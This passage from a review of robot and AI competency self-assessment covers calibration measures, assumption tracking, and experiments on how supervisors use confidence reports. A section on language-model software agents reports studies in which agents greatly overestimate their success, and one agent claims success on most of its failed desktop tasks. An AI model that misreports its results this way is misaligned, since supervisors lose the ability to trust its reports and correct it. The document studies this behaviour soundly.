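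Cao and colleagues tested the method on this navigation task, on a second simulated robot in a maze where moves had random results, and on a real robot arm that arranged blocks on a table. For the navigation task, they trained the system in two mazes and tested it in two others with longer time limits. They report accurate predictions in all three studies, including in tests where they changed the robot's hardware or surroundings partway through. In the second robot's maze, changing how strongly the system smoothed the checkers' readings over time had little effect on the results.

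These results support the method mainly for the kinds of problem the researchers anticipated, because they chose how to vary the robot and its surroundings and included violations of the assumptions in the training runs. The results are also less relevant to a launch decision than to a run in progress. Before the start, the system can check mostly inputs, such as whether the camera works. It can't tell whether the wheels turn at the expected speed, and the progress checkers have nothing to measure. A short test drive around the depot would give a truck some of these readings before it sets off.

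*Improving Robot Proficiency Self Assessment via Meta Assessment*, a follow-up paper by Cao, Crandall and Goodrich, adds a second model that assesses the first model's assessment. They found that the second model could discriminate well even where the first was much worse at it. This helps identify doubtful forecasts, but it requires even more data from past runs.

### Which method suits which problem

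Israelsen and colleagues doubt that designers can list every assumption, and they object that checking them all could take more computing than the planning itself. They also point out that a violated assumption may change the chance of success without deciding the result. This last point is weaker than it looks, because they describe the checkers as yes-or-no tests, while Cao and colleagues also allow graded readings, and the system learns from past runs how much the robot slows when the readings change. The objection about missing assumptions is stronger, particularly before launch, when the progress checkers can't yet compensate for them.

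Cao and colleagues criticize the five-factor approach because nobody has a systematic way to identify all the factors, assess them accurately and combine them. They acknowledge that their own method requires designers to spend time writing checkers that they could have spent improving the robot. They suggest using scores like those of Israelsen and colleagues as additional progress checkers, which would combine the two approaches.

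| Check | What it needs | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Planner-quality score | A better planner, many solved tasks and a model trained on the right features | Errors in the world model, which both planners share |
| Fit between model and logs | Logs from similar roads and a similar gang | Anything that has changed since, or that the logs don't record |
| Assumption tracking | A list of assumptions, a checker for each and past runs that include violations | Assumptions that nobody listed, and most problems that appear only once the robot moves |

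For the truck, the planner-quality score is most useful when the world model is reliable but the onboard computer may be too slow for the map. Assumption tracking works better for worn equipment, failed sensors or unusual conditions, but only if the truck has had similar problems before. Neither would replace a test of whether the software has the right goal.

All these methods can detect only what someone designed them to look for, as Israelsen and colleagues acknowledge about their own. In the navigation study, for instance, the software assumed a particular camera position, but the researchers wrote no checker for that assumption.

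Suppose the gang swaps its motorcycles for a van. The roadside sensors correctly detect no motorcycles. The simulations predict a safe delivery, the truck's planner matches the reference, the old logs fit the world model, and every checker gives a normal reading. A dispatcher who has heard about the van, which isn't in the report, should cancel the run however good the scores are.

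## How accurate machines' forecasts of their own success are

A single run can't show whether a machine was right to forecast an 80% chance of success, because runs with that chance still fail one time in five. Engineers have to compare many forecasts with their outcomes to judge how accurate the forecasts are.

### Calibration and discrimination

Calibration is how closely stated probabilities of success match observed success rates. A robot that reports 80% confidence on a set of trials should succeed on 80% of them (Zollo and Zemel, 2025, *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models*). Discrimination is the ability to tell runs that will succeed from runs that will fail.

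A report can have either property without the other. In the earlier example, half of all runs were easy, with a 0.9 chance of success, and half were hard, with a 0.4 chance. A report that gives 0.65 for every run is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help the dispatcher choose between runs. A report that gives 0.99 for easy runs and 0.80 for hard ones separates the two types but overstates the chances of both.

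Researchers use three common measures:

- *Expected calibration error* groups runs by their stated probability, finds the gap between the average forecast and the success rate in each group, and averages the gaps. Larger groups usually count for more. Zero is best.
- *AUC* (area under the curve) measures discrimination. It is the probability that a randomly chosen successful run had a higher forecast than a randomly chosen failed one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1.
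- The *Brier score* reflects both properties. It is the average of (forecast − result)², where the result is 1 for success and 0 for failure. Lower is better.

For example, a forecast of 0.9 adds 0.01 to the total if the run succeeds and 0.81 if it fails. If nine out of ten such runs succeed, their Brier score is 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.81 = 0.09.

The table compares three reports on the mix of easy and hard runs. The last column is for a dispatcher who believes the report and launches whenever it is above the threshold of 0.76.

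| Forecast for easy / hard runs | Calibration error | AUC | Brier score | Average payoff per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.65 / 0.65 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.23 | −2 |
| 0.90 / 0.40 | 0 | 0.77 | 0.17 | +1.5 |
| 0.99 / 0.80 | 0.25 | 0.77 | 0.25 | −7.5 |

The overconfident report separates successful runs from failed ones as well as the accurate report does, but it leads the dispatcher to launch every run, which is worse than having no report. Even the accurate report has a Brier score well above zero, because nobody can predict which of the easy runs will fail.

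None of these measures shows how well the system performs its task, as Israelsen and colleagues point out for the Brier score. A truck that the gang always catches gets a perfect Brier score of 0 if it always forecasts a 0% chance of success. A truck that completes 95% of its deliveries but always forecasts 50% scores 0.25. The dispatcher should launch only the second truck, despite its poor forecasts.

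### DARPA's four criteria

The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) ran a research programme called Competency-Aware Machine Learning. The programme's web page, DARPA's *CAML*, lists it as complete and describes its aim as learning systems that know their own abilities and the conditions in which those abilities apply. Keller's *Four U.S. technology companies take on self-aware artificial intelligence* names the contractors as SRI International, Raytheon BBN, Teledyne and BAE Systems.

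DARPA asked the teams to specify how they would validate their systems' self-assessments. Israelsen and colleagues list four criteria:

- *Coverage:* does the assessment include everything that affects competence?
- *Correctness:* does it get the effect of each influence right?
- *Fidelity:* does it predict the level of competence accurately?
- *Reliability:* does the system keep performing at the level it stated?

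BAE Systems tested its approach on a simulated self-driving car whose neural network estimated the distance to obstacles. The team generated 80,000 images in conditions such as rain, snow and darkness, and trained the network on half of them. *Measuring Competency of Machine Learning Systems and Enforcing Reliability* (Planer and Sierchio, 2022) reports coverage above 95%. Correctness was 90% when the system predicted which of several internal activity patterns the network would use, and 100% when it only had to predict how likely each pattern was. Fidelity was 80% with a few broad conditions and 99% with the full set.

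These percentages are hard to translate into a launch decision. Planer and Sierchio say they checked fidelity with the Brier score, but they don't explain how they turned that score, for which lower is better, into a percentage for which higher is better. They also give no result for reliability, which would matter most to a dispatcher, only an example requirement that the car should detect 99% of obstacles in time when it is sunny.

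### Forecasts from learned world models

DARPA also funded research that scored forecasts against results. Acharya, Russell and Ahmed (2022), in *Competency Assessment for Autonomous Agents using Deep Generative Models*, trained a world model on recorded movements and used it to simulate each attempt from its starting position, as an autonomous truck would before a launch. The two tasks, both performed in simulation, were balancing a pole on a moving cart and pushing a ball to a target with a jointed arm.

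Over 1,000 forecasts per task, the model's Brier score (lower is better) was 0.145 for the pole and 0.088 for the ball. Two simpler world models scored between 0.16 and 0.31. When random disturbances affected the cart, the main model scored 0.175 and the simpler ones scored 0.313 and 0.485, both worse than the 0.25 that forecasting 50% every time would have scored. The model that scored 0.485 predicted a single future for each attempt, so it could forecast only certain success or certain failure.

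A good Brier score may also just reflect an easy set of runs. If the arm succeeded on 90% of attempts, a forecast of 90% every time would score 0.09, almost the same as the model's 0.088. A supervisor comparing forecasters should check that each one does better than a constant forecast of the average success rate.

Machines find it harder to forecast their own success in unfamiliar conditions. In *Uncertainty Quantification for Competency Assessment of Autonomous Agents* (Acharya, Russell and Ahmed, 2022), the same researchers trained several world models for the arm and measured how much they disagreed. Disagreement suggests that the training data covered the situation poorly. The average forecast chance of success was 99.6% in normal conditions and 75.2% in noisy conditions that the training had included. In conditions outside the training data it was 84.3%, although the models disagreed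 most there.

A dispatcher with a threshold of 0.76 who saw only the forecasts would cancel the noisy but familiar run and launch the unfamiliar one. The paper calls its results preliminary and doesn't report how often the arm succeeded, so the 84.3% forecast may have been right. Still, a report should show the disagreement between models alongside the probability.

### Assessing the self-assessment

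Cao and colleagues built a second model to judge whether the forecasts from assumption-alignment tracking were right. The first model predicts success if it puts the probability above 0.5, and failure otherwise. The second estimates the chance that this prediction is correct, using four inputs:

- how closely the current readings match past ones;
- how confident the first model is in its prediction;
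- how much of the predicted total cost, such as time, the robot has already used;
- how much of the task it has completed.

They compared this with Platt scaling, a standard correction that fits a curve from stated probabilities to observed results.

| Method | Simulated navigation: AUC | Calibration error | Real robot arm: AUC | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 0.916 | 9.2% | 0.774 | 24.4% |
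| First model with Platt scaling | 0.911 | 0.7% | 0.774 | 1.8% |
| First model with extra training data | 0.985 | 3.9% | 0.886 | 17.1% |
| Second model | 0.939 | 0.7% | 0.948 | 2.6% |

Platt scaling nearly eliminated the calibration error but didn't improve discrimination, because it changes the probabilities without changing their order. The second model did well on both measures, but its AUC isn't directly comparable with the others because it measures how well the model separates correct predictions from incorrect ones. The first model's AUC measures how well it separates successes from failures.

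A supervisor would have to combine the two models' outputs to get the chance of success. If the first model predicts success and the second estimates a 95% chance that this prediction is correct, the chance of success is 95%. If the first predicts failure and the second's estimate is still 95%, the chance of success is 5%. Cao and colleagues leave the best way of combining the models to later research.

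The headline results are also less relevant before a launch, when the robot has used no time and completed none of the task, which leaves only the first two inputs. With those alone, the second model's AUC was 0.781 for navigation and 0.759 for the arm, with calibration errors of 6.9% and 12.0%. But these figures come from readings taken throughout the runs, so they are only a rough guide to how well the model would do at the start.

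### Robots run by vision-language-action models

Many of the vision-language-action models that control robots assign a probability to each possible movement, and these probabilities seem to offer a convenient measure of confidence. Zollo and Zemel tested four models in simulation, averaging the probabilities of the chosen movements, mostly before the robot had moved. Confidence was systematically too high for some parts of a movement and too low for others, perhaps because opening or closing the gripper appears in almost every training example while rotating the wrist is rarer. The researchers therefore proposed correcting the confidence for each part separately. Averaging the confidence over several wordings of the same instruction, such as "pick up the coffee cup" and "grab the mug", also consistently reduced the calibration error.

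A robot can be confident about its next movement and still fail the task. *CalVLA* (2026) attributes this to training that teaches a model to imitate demonstrated movements but not to predict whether they will lead to success. The paper's method trains the model further on the outcomes of its own attempts, so that it assigns higher confidence to successful attempts than to failed ones at the same task.

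Some newer robots produce continuous movements and have no such probabilities to average, so *VLAConf* (Huang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) measures how familiar a situation is from successful demonstrations. It gives each training example a random string of +1s and −1s and trains a small network to predict it. The network can memorise the string for a situation that occurred once, but if a situation occurred 100 times with different strings, the best prediction is their average, which is close to zero. A small output therefore indicates a familiar situation. *VLAConf* then uses labelled successes and failures to convert this measure into a probability.

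In simulated tests, this method gave better forecasts than the alternatives, and handing low-confidence runs to an expert raised the success rate compared with never intervening. Handing over runs at random might also have raised it, so that comparison alone is weak evidence that the forecasts were accurate. The method assumes that familiar situations are more likely to end well. Its final step needs some failed runs, which Huang and colleagues note can be scarce, expensive or unsafe to collect.

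### Software agents that overestimate themselves

Much of the 2026 evidence concerns software agents built on language models, which write code or operate a computer. Their forecasts usually come from asking the model for a probability, so the figures below show what can happen when a supervisor asks a capable system how likely it is to succeed. They don't predict how overconfident a truck would be, because the truck's forecasts come from simulating runs.

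In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave three models 100 difficult programming tasks. A separate copy of each model estimated the chance of success before the work, during it and after seeing the finished code.

| Model | Tasks solved | Average estimate afterwards | AUC before | AUC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 73% | 0.62 | 0.58 |
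| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 0.64 | 0.55 |

All three models greatly overestimated their success. Gemini's estimates before starting averaged 99%, which left almost no room to distinguish easy tasks from hard ones. Estimates made beforehand distinguished successes from failures slightly better than those made afterwards, although the differences were not statistically significant. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that plausible-looking code makes the model give less weight to the difficulty of the task.

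GPT's and Claude's estimates of their own success usually fell as they worked, but by about as much on tasks that succeeded as on tasks that failed. A second opinion from another model also helped little. Before the work began, all three models made the same prediction on 87% of tasks, and only 13% of these shared predictions were correct.

Asking the reviewing model to look for bugs reduced the calibration error from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude. Platt scaling reduced GPT's error to 0.01. Because GPT's estimates barely separated successes from failures, the rescaled estimates would mostly be close to its average success rate of 35%. They would be well calibrated, but a supervisor could not use them to pick out the tasks worth attempting.

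*Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) also found that agents' stated confidence consistently exceeded their success rate. It suggests that agents tend to justify actions they have already chosen, and it recommends using stated confidence only to rank tasks until someone recalibrates it.

Training can make a machine's forecasts of its own success more accurate. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) rewarded a small language model according to how close its stated confidence was to the final result. The reward was 1 minus the squared error, so a model with a 60% chance of success does best on average by stating 60%. In simulated household tasks, the calibration error fell from 0.42 to below 0.12 without reducing the success rate. The trained model was better at predicting from its first step which tasks it was likely to fail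 than at distinguishing good attempts from bad ones at the same task. The first ability matters more for a launch decision.

Hathidara also found that some of the forecasts' apparent skill came from their timing. In recorded runs, a predictor that used only the step number and the length of the model's output achieved an AUC of 0.79 to 0.86. Studies that pool forecasts from different moments in a run may therefore overstate how well a system can forecast its own success before the run starts.

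Recognising a problem doesn't guarantee that an agent will stop. Chen, Hayashi and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Self-Awareness*, tested an agent on tasks that were impossible or lacked necessary information, such as recovering eleven records when only five had ever existed. It identified the obstacle in 54 of 64 cases (84%) but responded correctly in only 26 (41%). A response counted as correct only if the agent stopped, gave the right reason and didn't invent a result, so it may also have stopped in some of the other cases.

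Rewarding an agent only for stopping can make it worse at tasks it could complete. Chen and colleagues adjusted the software around a model to improve its responses to blocked tasks. On new customer-service tasks, the adjusted version handled blocked requests no better than the original, and its success on feasible ones fell from 19 of 32 to 9 of 32. Each task ran only once, so the size of the drop is uncertain.

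A more capable agent may be less likely to report failure. In *CURA* (Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues, 2026), an agent fully solved 290 of 361 desktop computer tasks. Of its 71 failures, 64 ended with a claim of success, and it never used its command for declaring failure. A weaker agent solved 113 of the same tasks but declared failure 142 times. The two agents differed in design as well as ability, so this comparison can't establish that greater ability caused the difference in reporting. The stronger system also ran a separate check before starting each task, which rejected 20 of 27 impossible tasks and no feasible ones.

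### Correcting a report from its record

A supervisor can correct an overconfident report without knowing why it is wrong. If runs with a reported 90% chance of success have succeeded 60% of the time, the dispatcher should use 60% for the next such run and cancel it, because 60% is below the truck's threshold of 76%. Launching would lose an average of 10 at the corrected probability, rather than gain an average of 5 at the reported one.

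With only a few past runs, the dispatcher shouldn't discard the report. Three successes in five runs is also 60%, but even if the report were accurate, five runs would produce three or fewer successes 8% of the time. One compromise is to use the report as the starting opinion in the Beta calculation, counting 90% as nine successes in ten runs. After three successes in five runs, the estimate is 12/15 = 0.80, and the dispatcher can still launch. After 12 successes in 20, it is 21/30 = 0.70, and the dispatcher should cancel. A dispatcher who has little trust in the software could count the report as fewer than ten runs.

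There may be too few runs at each reported level to correct them separately. Platt scaling uses all of them to fit a single curve:

corrected probability = 1/(1 + e^(−(αc + β)))

Here c is the reported probability, and α and β are the values that best fit the record. Suppose a machine succeeds 60% of the time when it reports 90%, and 20% of the time when it reports 50%. The curve through these points has α = 4.48 and β = −3.63. It converts a report of 70% to 38% and a report of 100% to 70%, so with that record no report could justify launching the truck.

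The correction applies only while the system and its conditions stay much the same. When Kumar and colleagues gave the agent a stronger planner but kept the same failure alarm, the rate of false alarms tripled. A major software update could likewise make a truck's correction outdated.

### The missing outcomes of cancelled runs

Underconfident reports can go unnoticed because the dispatcher never learns how cancelled runs would have ended, whereas overconfident reports lead to visible failures. If the truck reports a 60% chance of success for every night delivery, the dispatcher cancels them all. If the true chance is 90%, each cancellation gives up an average of 7.

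The dispatcher's judgement can also make the reports look more accurate than they are. Suppose the truck reports a 90% chance of success for each of 100 runs. The dispatcher launches 60 in good weather, of which 48 succeed, and cancels 40 in bad weather, of which 12 would have succeeded. The recorded success rate is 80%, which is above the threshold, but the rate for all 100 runs would have been 60%. The 80% figure is right for a dispatcher who keeps cancelling in bad weather. A replacement who relies on the report alone, or an automatic rule based on it, would launch too many runs.

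Researchers can avoid this gap by letting every run finish. Because Kumar and colleagues let their agent continue after each alarm and saw which of those runs succeeded, they could calculate that stopping at every alarm would have cut its success rate from 80.3% to 72.3%.

Outside the laboratory, a dispatcher can occasionally launch a run that they would normally cancel. They should choose these runs at random, because picking the most promising ones would bring the bias back. In the weather example, the dispatcher might launch a random quarter of the 40 doubtful runs. Each of those ten results stands for four runs, so if three succeed, the estimated success rate for all 100 runs is (48 + 3 × 4)/100 = 60%.

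At a 30% chance of success, each trial launch costs an average of 23 more than cancelling, so ten trials cost as much as 23 successful deliveries bring in. Trials close to the threshold are more likely to change a decision and cost less, only 3 more than cancelling at a 70% chance of success. Using an empty or older truck would reduce the loss further, if the gang treats it like any other. Trial launches are harder to justify if the vehicle is irreplaceable or a failure could injure someone.

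Simulating the cancelled runs avoids those risks, but using the world model that produced the original forecast would repeat its errors. A separate simulator is better, especially if engineers have compared it with real runs in similar conditions. If roadside sensors recorded the gang's movements on the night of a cancelled run, engineers can also check whether the truck would have met the gang on its planned route. They would still have to guess how the gang would have reacted to the truck.

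## How people decide with a report in front of them

An accurate forecast is useful only if it leads supervisors to make better decisions. Researchers have tested whether it does by giving self-assessment reports to some people and not others, then comparing how their runs turned out. These experiments can show that a report helps people, but showing that a human supervisor is needed would require a comparison with a computer that launches every run whose forecast is above a set threshold.

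### The dispatcher experiment

Brett Israelsen turned the doughnut delivery into an online game for his 2019 doctoral dissertation, and he and his colleagues summarise the results in their later paper. He hired 255 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, to play the dispatcher. They saw random maps of the truck, the gang and the destination, and approved or cancelled each delivery. Depending on their group, they also saw the outcome score, the planner-quality score, both or neither, with the scores translated into words. Participants gained a reward when an approved delivery arrived, lost a lot if the gang caught the truck, and lost a little if they cancelled.

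Participants who saw both scores completed significantly more deliveries on average than the other groups. Deliveries alone would be a poor measure of judgement, because approving every run completes the most. In the earlier mix of easy and hard runs, launching all 100 completes about 65 deliveries but loses 750 points overall, while launching only the easy half completes 45 and gains 150. The penalty for captures discouraged reckless approvals, so the extra deliveries probably reflect better choices, but participants' earnings would be a more direct measure.

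It is also unclear why the planner-quality score helped. These dispatchers could not give a weak planner more time, and an accurate forecast would already have accounted for its weakness. One possible reason is that the outcome score usually penalises delay as well as capture, while participants were paid for avoiding capture. Another is that translating the outcome score into words hid differences between runs, which the planner-quality score partly revealed.

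Trust in the truck's planner was only slightly higher in the group that saw both scores. Israelsen and colleagues take this small effect as a sign that the reports gave people reasonable expectations and did not simply impress them, but average trust can't show that. Suppose dispatchers without a report think every run has a 0.65 chance of success. An accurate report raises this to 0.9 for the easy half and lowers it to 0.4 for the hard half. Average trust stays at 0.65, although a dispatcher now gains 3.5 more per run. A report that swapped the two estimates would also leave the average at 0.65. To tell these cases apart, researchers have to compare trust with results run by run.

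### Accurate reports and random ones

*Investigating the Effects of Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment on Trust and Performance* (Conlon, Szafir and Ahmed, 2022) tested what people do when the report is worthless. Its 155 online participants had to get a simulated robot across a grid to a goal. They could drive it by hand or let it drive itself, switching at any time, or they could abort the mission. Falling into a crater ended the mission. Debris knocked the robot off course only when it was driving itself. Participants could see only the robot's immediate surroundings and the areas it had already explored.

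Before some missions, a sentence above the map described the robot's confidence in reaching the goal, using one of five labels from "very bad" to "very good". Some participants got informed reports, with labels based on the outcome score from 100 simulated runs. Others got labels the software picked at random. Everyone also completed missions without a report.

Missions failed significantly less often with informed reports than with none. The paper calls the effect moderate and puts it at 0.22 on a scale from 0 to 1 (Cramér's V). However, its test result, a χ² of 19.8 across 904 missions, gives √(19.8/904) = 0.15, which is usually considered small. The test also treats every mission as independent, although each participant completed about eight, so the result is less certain than it looks.

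The experiment doesn't show that the accuracy of the reports reduced the failures. Participants aborted more missions when they had a report, and any sentence about confidence might make people more careful. Comparing informed reports with random ones would settle the question, but Conlon and colleagues left random reports out of this test. The experiment may also understate how much an accurate report can help. For some participants, the robot moved at random half the time. As the paper describes them, the simulations behind the informed reports assumed that the robot always followed its policy, so informed reports about this robot would have been too optimistic.

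People tended to follow the reports whether or not they were accurate. They drove more themselves when the label was "bad" or "very bad" than when it was "fair" or better, and this held when the researchers analysed random and informed reports together. Someone who takes over from a capable robot because of a random "very bad" is relying too much on the report and too little on the robot. Measuring only how often people use the robot would miss their overreliance on the report.

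Following a worthless report can be worse than having none. If launching a truck run averages −7.5 and cancelling it scores −2, a dispatcher who launches only the runs a report labels "easy" will average 0.5 × (−7.5) + 0.5 × (−2) = −4.75 per run when the report labels half the runs "easy" at random, compared with −2 for cancelling every run.

Participants still let the robot do some of the driving when an informed report was "bad" or "very bad", and Conlon and colleagues suggest looking into a possible bias towards automation. The scoring may be a simpler explanation. Participants started each mission with 5 points and lost 0.1 for every move they made by hand, so it made sense to let the robot drive wherever the ground was clear.

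As in the truck experiment, the reports affected decisions more than trust. Participants rated a robot that drove well higher on both reliability and capability than one that often moved at random, by at least one standard deviation. Informed reports raised the ratings by only about a tenth of a standard deviation, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The conference paper *I'm Confident This Will End Poorly* (2022) nevertheless lists "increased trust" among its results. Conlon's project page, *Evaluating the impacts of a priori robot competency assessments on human decision-making*, lists both papers under the same study of 155 people, so they count as one piece of evidence.

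There is less evidence from physical robots. Israelsen and colleagues cite a study by Conlon, Ahmed and Szafir (2024), *Event-triggered robot self-assessment to aid in autonomy adjustment*, as having similar findings, but that paper describes its work with a human supervisor as a small demonstration. In a follow-up project, *Evaluating a Competency-Aware Robot for an Autonomous Exploration Mission*, 21 people worked with a live ground robot that forecast its competence before the run and updated the forecast during it. The project examined whether this helped people divide their attention between the robot and other tasks, but its page gives no results.

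### A machine that asks for help

A system can also alert the supervisor directly when it needs help. Researchers at HRL Laboratories, a California research company, tested this in *Self-assessment in machines boosts human Trust* (2025). Participants worked with two image classifiers, programs that name the object in a picture. Both were right 80% of the time. One based its confidence on the probability it assigned to its chosen label, which is often high even when the label is wrong. The other used a separate network trained to predict whether the label was correct.

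For each of 50 images, the screen showed whether the classifier needed assistance, and the participant had five seconds to decide whether to take over. The team scored 100 if the participant took over when the classifier was wrong or left it alone when it was right, and 0 otherwise. Better self-assessment improved team performance by about 5% and trust by about 40%, even though the classifiers were equally accurate.

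The gain in trust is hard to interpret. Participants rated their trust just after seeing the classifier's label and its confidence in that label, so a classifier that was often confidently wrong would have looked bad whether or not it had affected their decisions. The experiment was also small, with two rounds of eight people recruited at the company's laboratory. Participants could recognise most of the objects themselves, whereas a dispatcher can't tell from looking at a map whether the truck will escape.

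In the first round, the system also adjusted how readily it asked for help. It started by asking whenever its confidence was below 50%. That cutoff fell by five points each time a participant ignored a request and rose by five each time a participant took over unasked. This might reduce annoying requests, but it would be a bad way to set a launch threshold. A dispatcher who ignored several warnings would get fewer of them, even though losing the truck would be just as bad as before.

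The researchers modelled their experiment on a 2021 study in which people's trust in a classifier depended mainly on its accuracy and did not increase when they were shown its confidence. They suspect the confidence values in that study were poor. A dispatcher likewise has reason to check how accurate a report has been in the past before worrying about how it looks.

### Showing a planner's uncertainty

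Supervisors of several vehicles often have to accept or reject a plan proposed by software. In *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human–Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management* (Mercado, Rupp and colleagues, 2016), participants played the operator of a mixed group of unmanned vehicles. The researchers varied how much the software revealed about its plans and reasoning, or its transparency, and studied the effects on performance, trust and workload.

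In a series of US Army Research Laboratory experiments on this kind of task, people working with more transparent software were better at accepting its correct plans and rejecting its incorrect ones, according to the trade magazine Military Embedded Systems. This is better evidence that transparency helps than a rise in trust would be, because people who simply became more trusting would also have accepted more of the incorrect plans.

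Stowers, Kasdaglis and colleagues (2017), in *Insights Into Human-Agent Teaming*, found that transparency improved performance, usability and trust, but showing uncertainty could reduce usability and trust. The lower trust may be appropriate, since people should trust a doubtful plan less. Lower usability matters more if it means operators find the display harder to use under time pressure.

Whether uncertainty about the forecast should affect a launch decision depends on what else the dispatcher can do. Suppose the truck's chance of success is 0.96 if a bridge is open and 0.60 if it is closed, and both are equally likely. The average is 0.78, just above the threshold of 0.76. A dispatcher who can only launch or cancel should launch, because launching loses 1 on average and cancelling loses 2. The decision would be the same if the report had given only the 0.78, because the expected payoff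 depends only on the average chance of success.

If the dispatcher can phone someone about the bridge, it helps a great deal to see the two possibilities separately. Launching is worth 8 if the bridge is open, and the dispatcher would cancel for −2 if it is closed, so the average becomes +3. The phone call is worth up to 4 points, which the dispatcher couldn't tell from a report containing only "0.78". A supervisor who can't check anything may be better off without this detail, since they could take fright at the 0.60 and cancel a run that they should launch.

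### Numbers, labels and explanations

The truck and navigation experiments both reported their scores in words. Words are easy to read, but the supervisor can't compare them with a launch threshold. In the navigation game, a participant ended with 0 points after a failure, 2 after an abort and 5 after a success without any manual driving. If the choice was between aborting and letting the robot continue alone, aborting was better when the robot's chance of success was below 2/5, or 40%.

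The robot's rewards were −1 per move, +100 for reaching the goal and −100 for falling into a crater. Suppose a successful run takes 30 moves and a failed one ends after 15. The standard outcome-score formula then gives these chances of success for each label. (The formula printed in the paper can't produce both positive and negative scores.)

| Label | Outcome score | Chance of success in this example |
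|---|---|---|
| very bad | below −0.75 | below 19% |
| bad | −0.75 to −0.25 | 19% to 50% |
| fair | −0.25 to 0.25 | 50% to 73% |
| good | 0.25 to 0.75 | 73% to 92% |
| very good | above 0.75 | above 92% |

The 40% threshold falls in the middle of "bad", so participants can't tell from that label whether to abort. The middle label, "fair", covers only chances above about 50%, so, as in the drone study, it doesn't mean even odds. A dispatcher with a threshold of 0.76 would have the same problem with "good", which includes runs on both sides of that threshold.

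The same label can also stand for different scores in different systems. A score of 0.6 was "good" in the navigation game but "very good" in the study of surveillance drones, where that label started at 0.5. A supervisor who works with both vehicles would have no reason to suspect that the labels differ.

A probability avoids these problems if the dispatcher knows the threshold. But it can look more reliable than it is, so the report should give the track record next to it, for example, "80% in simulation; past runs with this forecast succeeded 74% of the time." If the record is long enough, the dispatcher should use the 74% and cancel.

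If the threshold for launching is fixed, the report can recommend "launch" or "cancel". This format is the easiest to follow, but it hides the chance of success. A dispatcher who gets "cancel" for a truck carrying urgently needed medicine can't tell whether that chance was 75%, which might justify the trip, or 5%.

Explanations are useful because they show what the forecast takes into account. A dispatcher who has heard that the gang now drives a van can't tell from "90%" whether the forecast accounts for that. If the report adds that the roadside sensors have detected no motorcycles near the route, the dispatcher can see that the forecast is based on motorcycles and may be wrong. But for a dispatcher with no other information to compare it with, the explanation is mainly more to read, and it may make a bad forecast more persuasive.

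A sensible report would therefore start with the probability and its track record, then list the few facts that a dispatcher might know to be wrong or out of date. The experiments described here didn't compare this format with labels or recommendations, so its advantage is only inferred.

### What a person adds to a fixed rule

A supervisor who knows only what is in the report can't do better than a fixed rule. If the success rate of past runs with the same report is above the threshold, launching is better on average every time that report appears, and if it is below, cancelling is better. A supervisor who launches some runs with the same report and cancels others will do worse on average. A computer can apply the rule without getting tired or impatient.

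The argument depends on the rule using corrected probabilities and the right payoffs, and on the supervisor having no other knowledge. A person can still help by correcting the probabilities, setting the payoffs, or adding knowledge the rule doesn't use.

In the earlier example, the report is right 80% of the time. Runs that it labels "easy" succeed 80% of the time, and launching them all while canceling the rest averages −1 per run. The dispatcher might sometimes hear local news that affects a fifth of the "easy" runs, such as the gang's switch to a van. Those runs would have only a 20% chance of success, and the others would have a 95% chance.

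| Decision on runs labelled "easy" | Average payoff over all runs |
|---|---|
| Launch all of them (the fixed rule) | −1.0 |
| Cancel the fifth affected by the news | +1.8 |
| Cancel a fifth at random | −1.2 |

Both dispatchers override a fifth of the report's "easy" labels, so they look the same to an observer. The one who acts on the news gains 2.8 per run over the rule, while the one who acts on a vague feeling loses 0.2.

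Nir Douer and Joachim Meyer have proposed a measure of human responsibility that runs into this difficulty. It asks how uncertain the final choice would still be to someone who knew everything the system had supplied, as a share of the total uncertainty about the choice:

responsibility = H(choice | report)/H(choice)

Here H is entropy, the standard measure of uncertainty in information theory. A dispatcher who always follows the report has a responsibility of 0, because the report determines the choice. For each of the two dispatchers who cancel a fifth of the "easy" runs, responsibility is 0.36/0.97, or 37%. The measure shows how much the person influences the decision but not whether that influence improves it, so a dispatcher who ignored the report and tossed a coin would score 100%.

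The score is still a useful test of whether human approval is more than a formality. If a company's dispatchers score close to zero over hundreds of runs, the company is in effect using an automatic rule, whatever its official procedures are. If they score higher, the company still needs to check whether their overrides helped. In Douer and Meyer's own laboratory experiments, people who were poor at a classification task relied too little on a system that was better at it.

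Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) found a similar pattern in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, a meta-analysis of 106 experiments. People working with an AI system did worse on average than the better of the two alone. The losses were in decision-making tasks. Combinations tended to gain when the people alone outperformed the AI alone, and to lose when the AI was better.

A dispatcher who knows little about the truck is probably in the second group. But even someone who is a worse judge overall can improve the results by overriding the system because of a fact it lacks, as the news about the van shows. The meta-analysis suggests that people often override without such a fact. A company could ask dispatchers to name the fact missing from the report each time they override it, which would discourage overrides based on mood and give engineers a list of things to add.

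Supervisors should have a stronger reason for an override when the forecast is further from the threshold. Cancelling a run with a 0.80 chance of success lowers the average payoff by only 2, so weak evidence can justify it, but cancelling one with a 0.95 chance lowers it by 9.5.

Field experience gives some idea of what operators know that robots don't. *Human-Robot Team Performance Compared to Full Robot Autonomy* (2022) covers 16 search-and-rescue missions, some with a human operator and some with the robots working alone, modelled on a DARPA underground robotics contest. Operators gave several reasons for stepping in, including sending robots to the most promising areas, guiding them over rough ground and keeping them coordinated. A dispatcher might also know which areas are most promising, but couldn't guide or coordinate the robots without control during the run.

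After watching the robots work alone, the operators rated them as more competent and were less likely to intervene in later missions. Supervisors rarely get this kind of feedback, because when they intervene or cancel a run, they can't see what would have happened if they hadn't.

### Setting the stakes and taking responsibility

If a rule replaces the dispatcher, someone still has to decide what counts as success and how bad each failure would be, but nobody has to approve every run. A manager can make these decisions once for doughnut deliveries, and the computer can apply them to a thousand runs.

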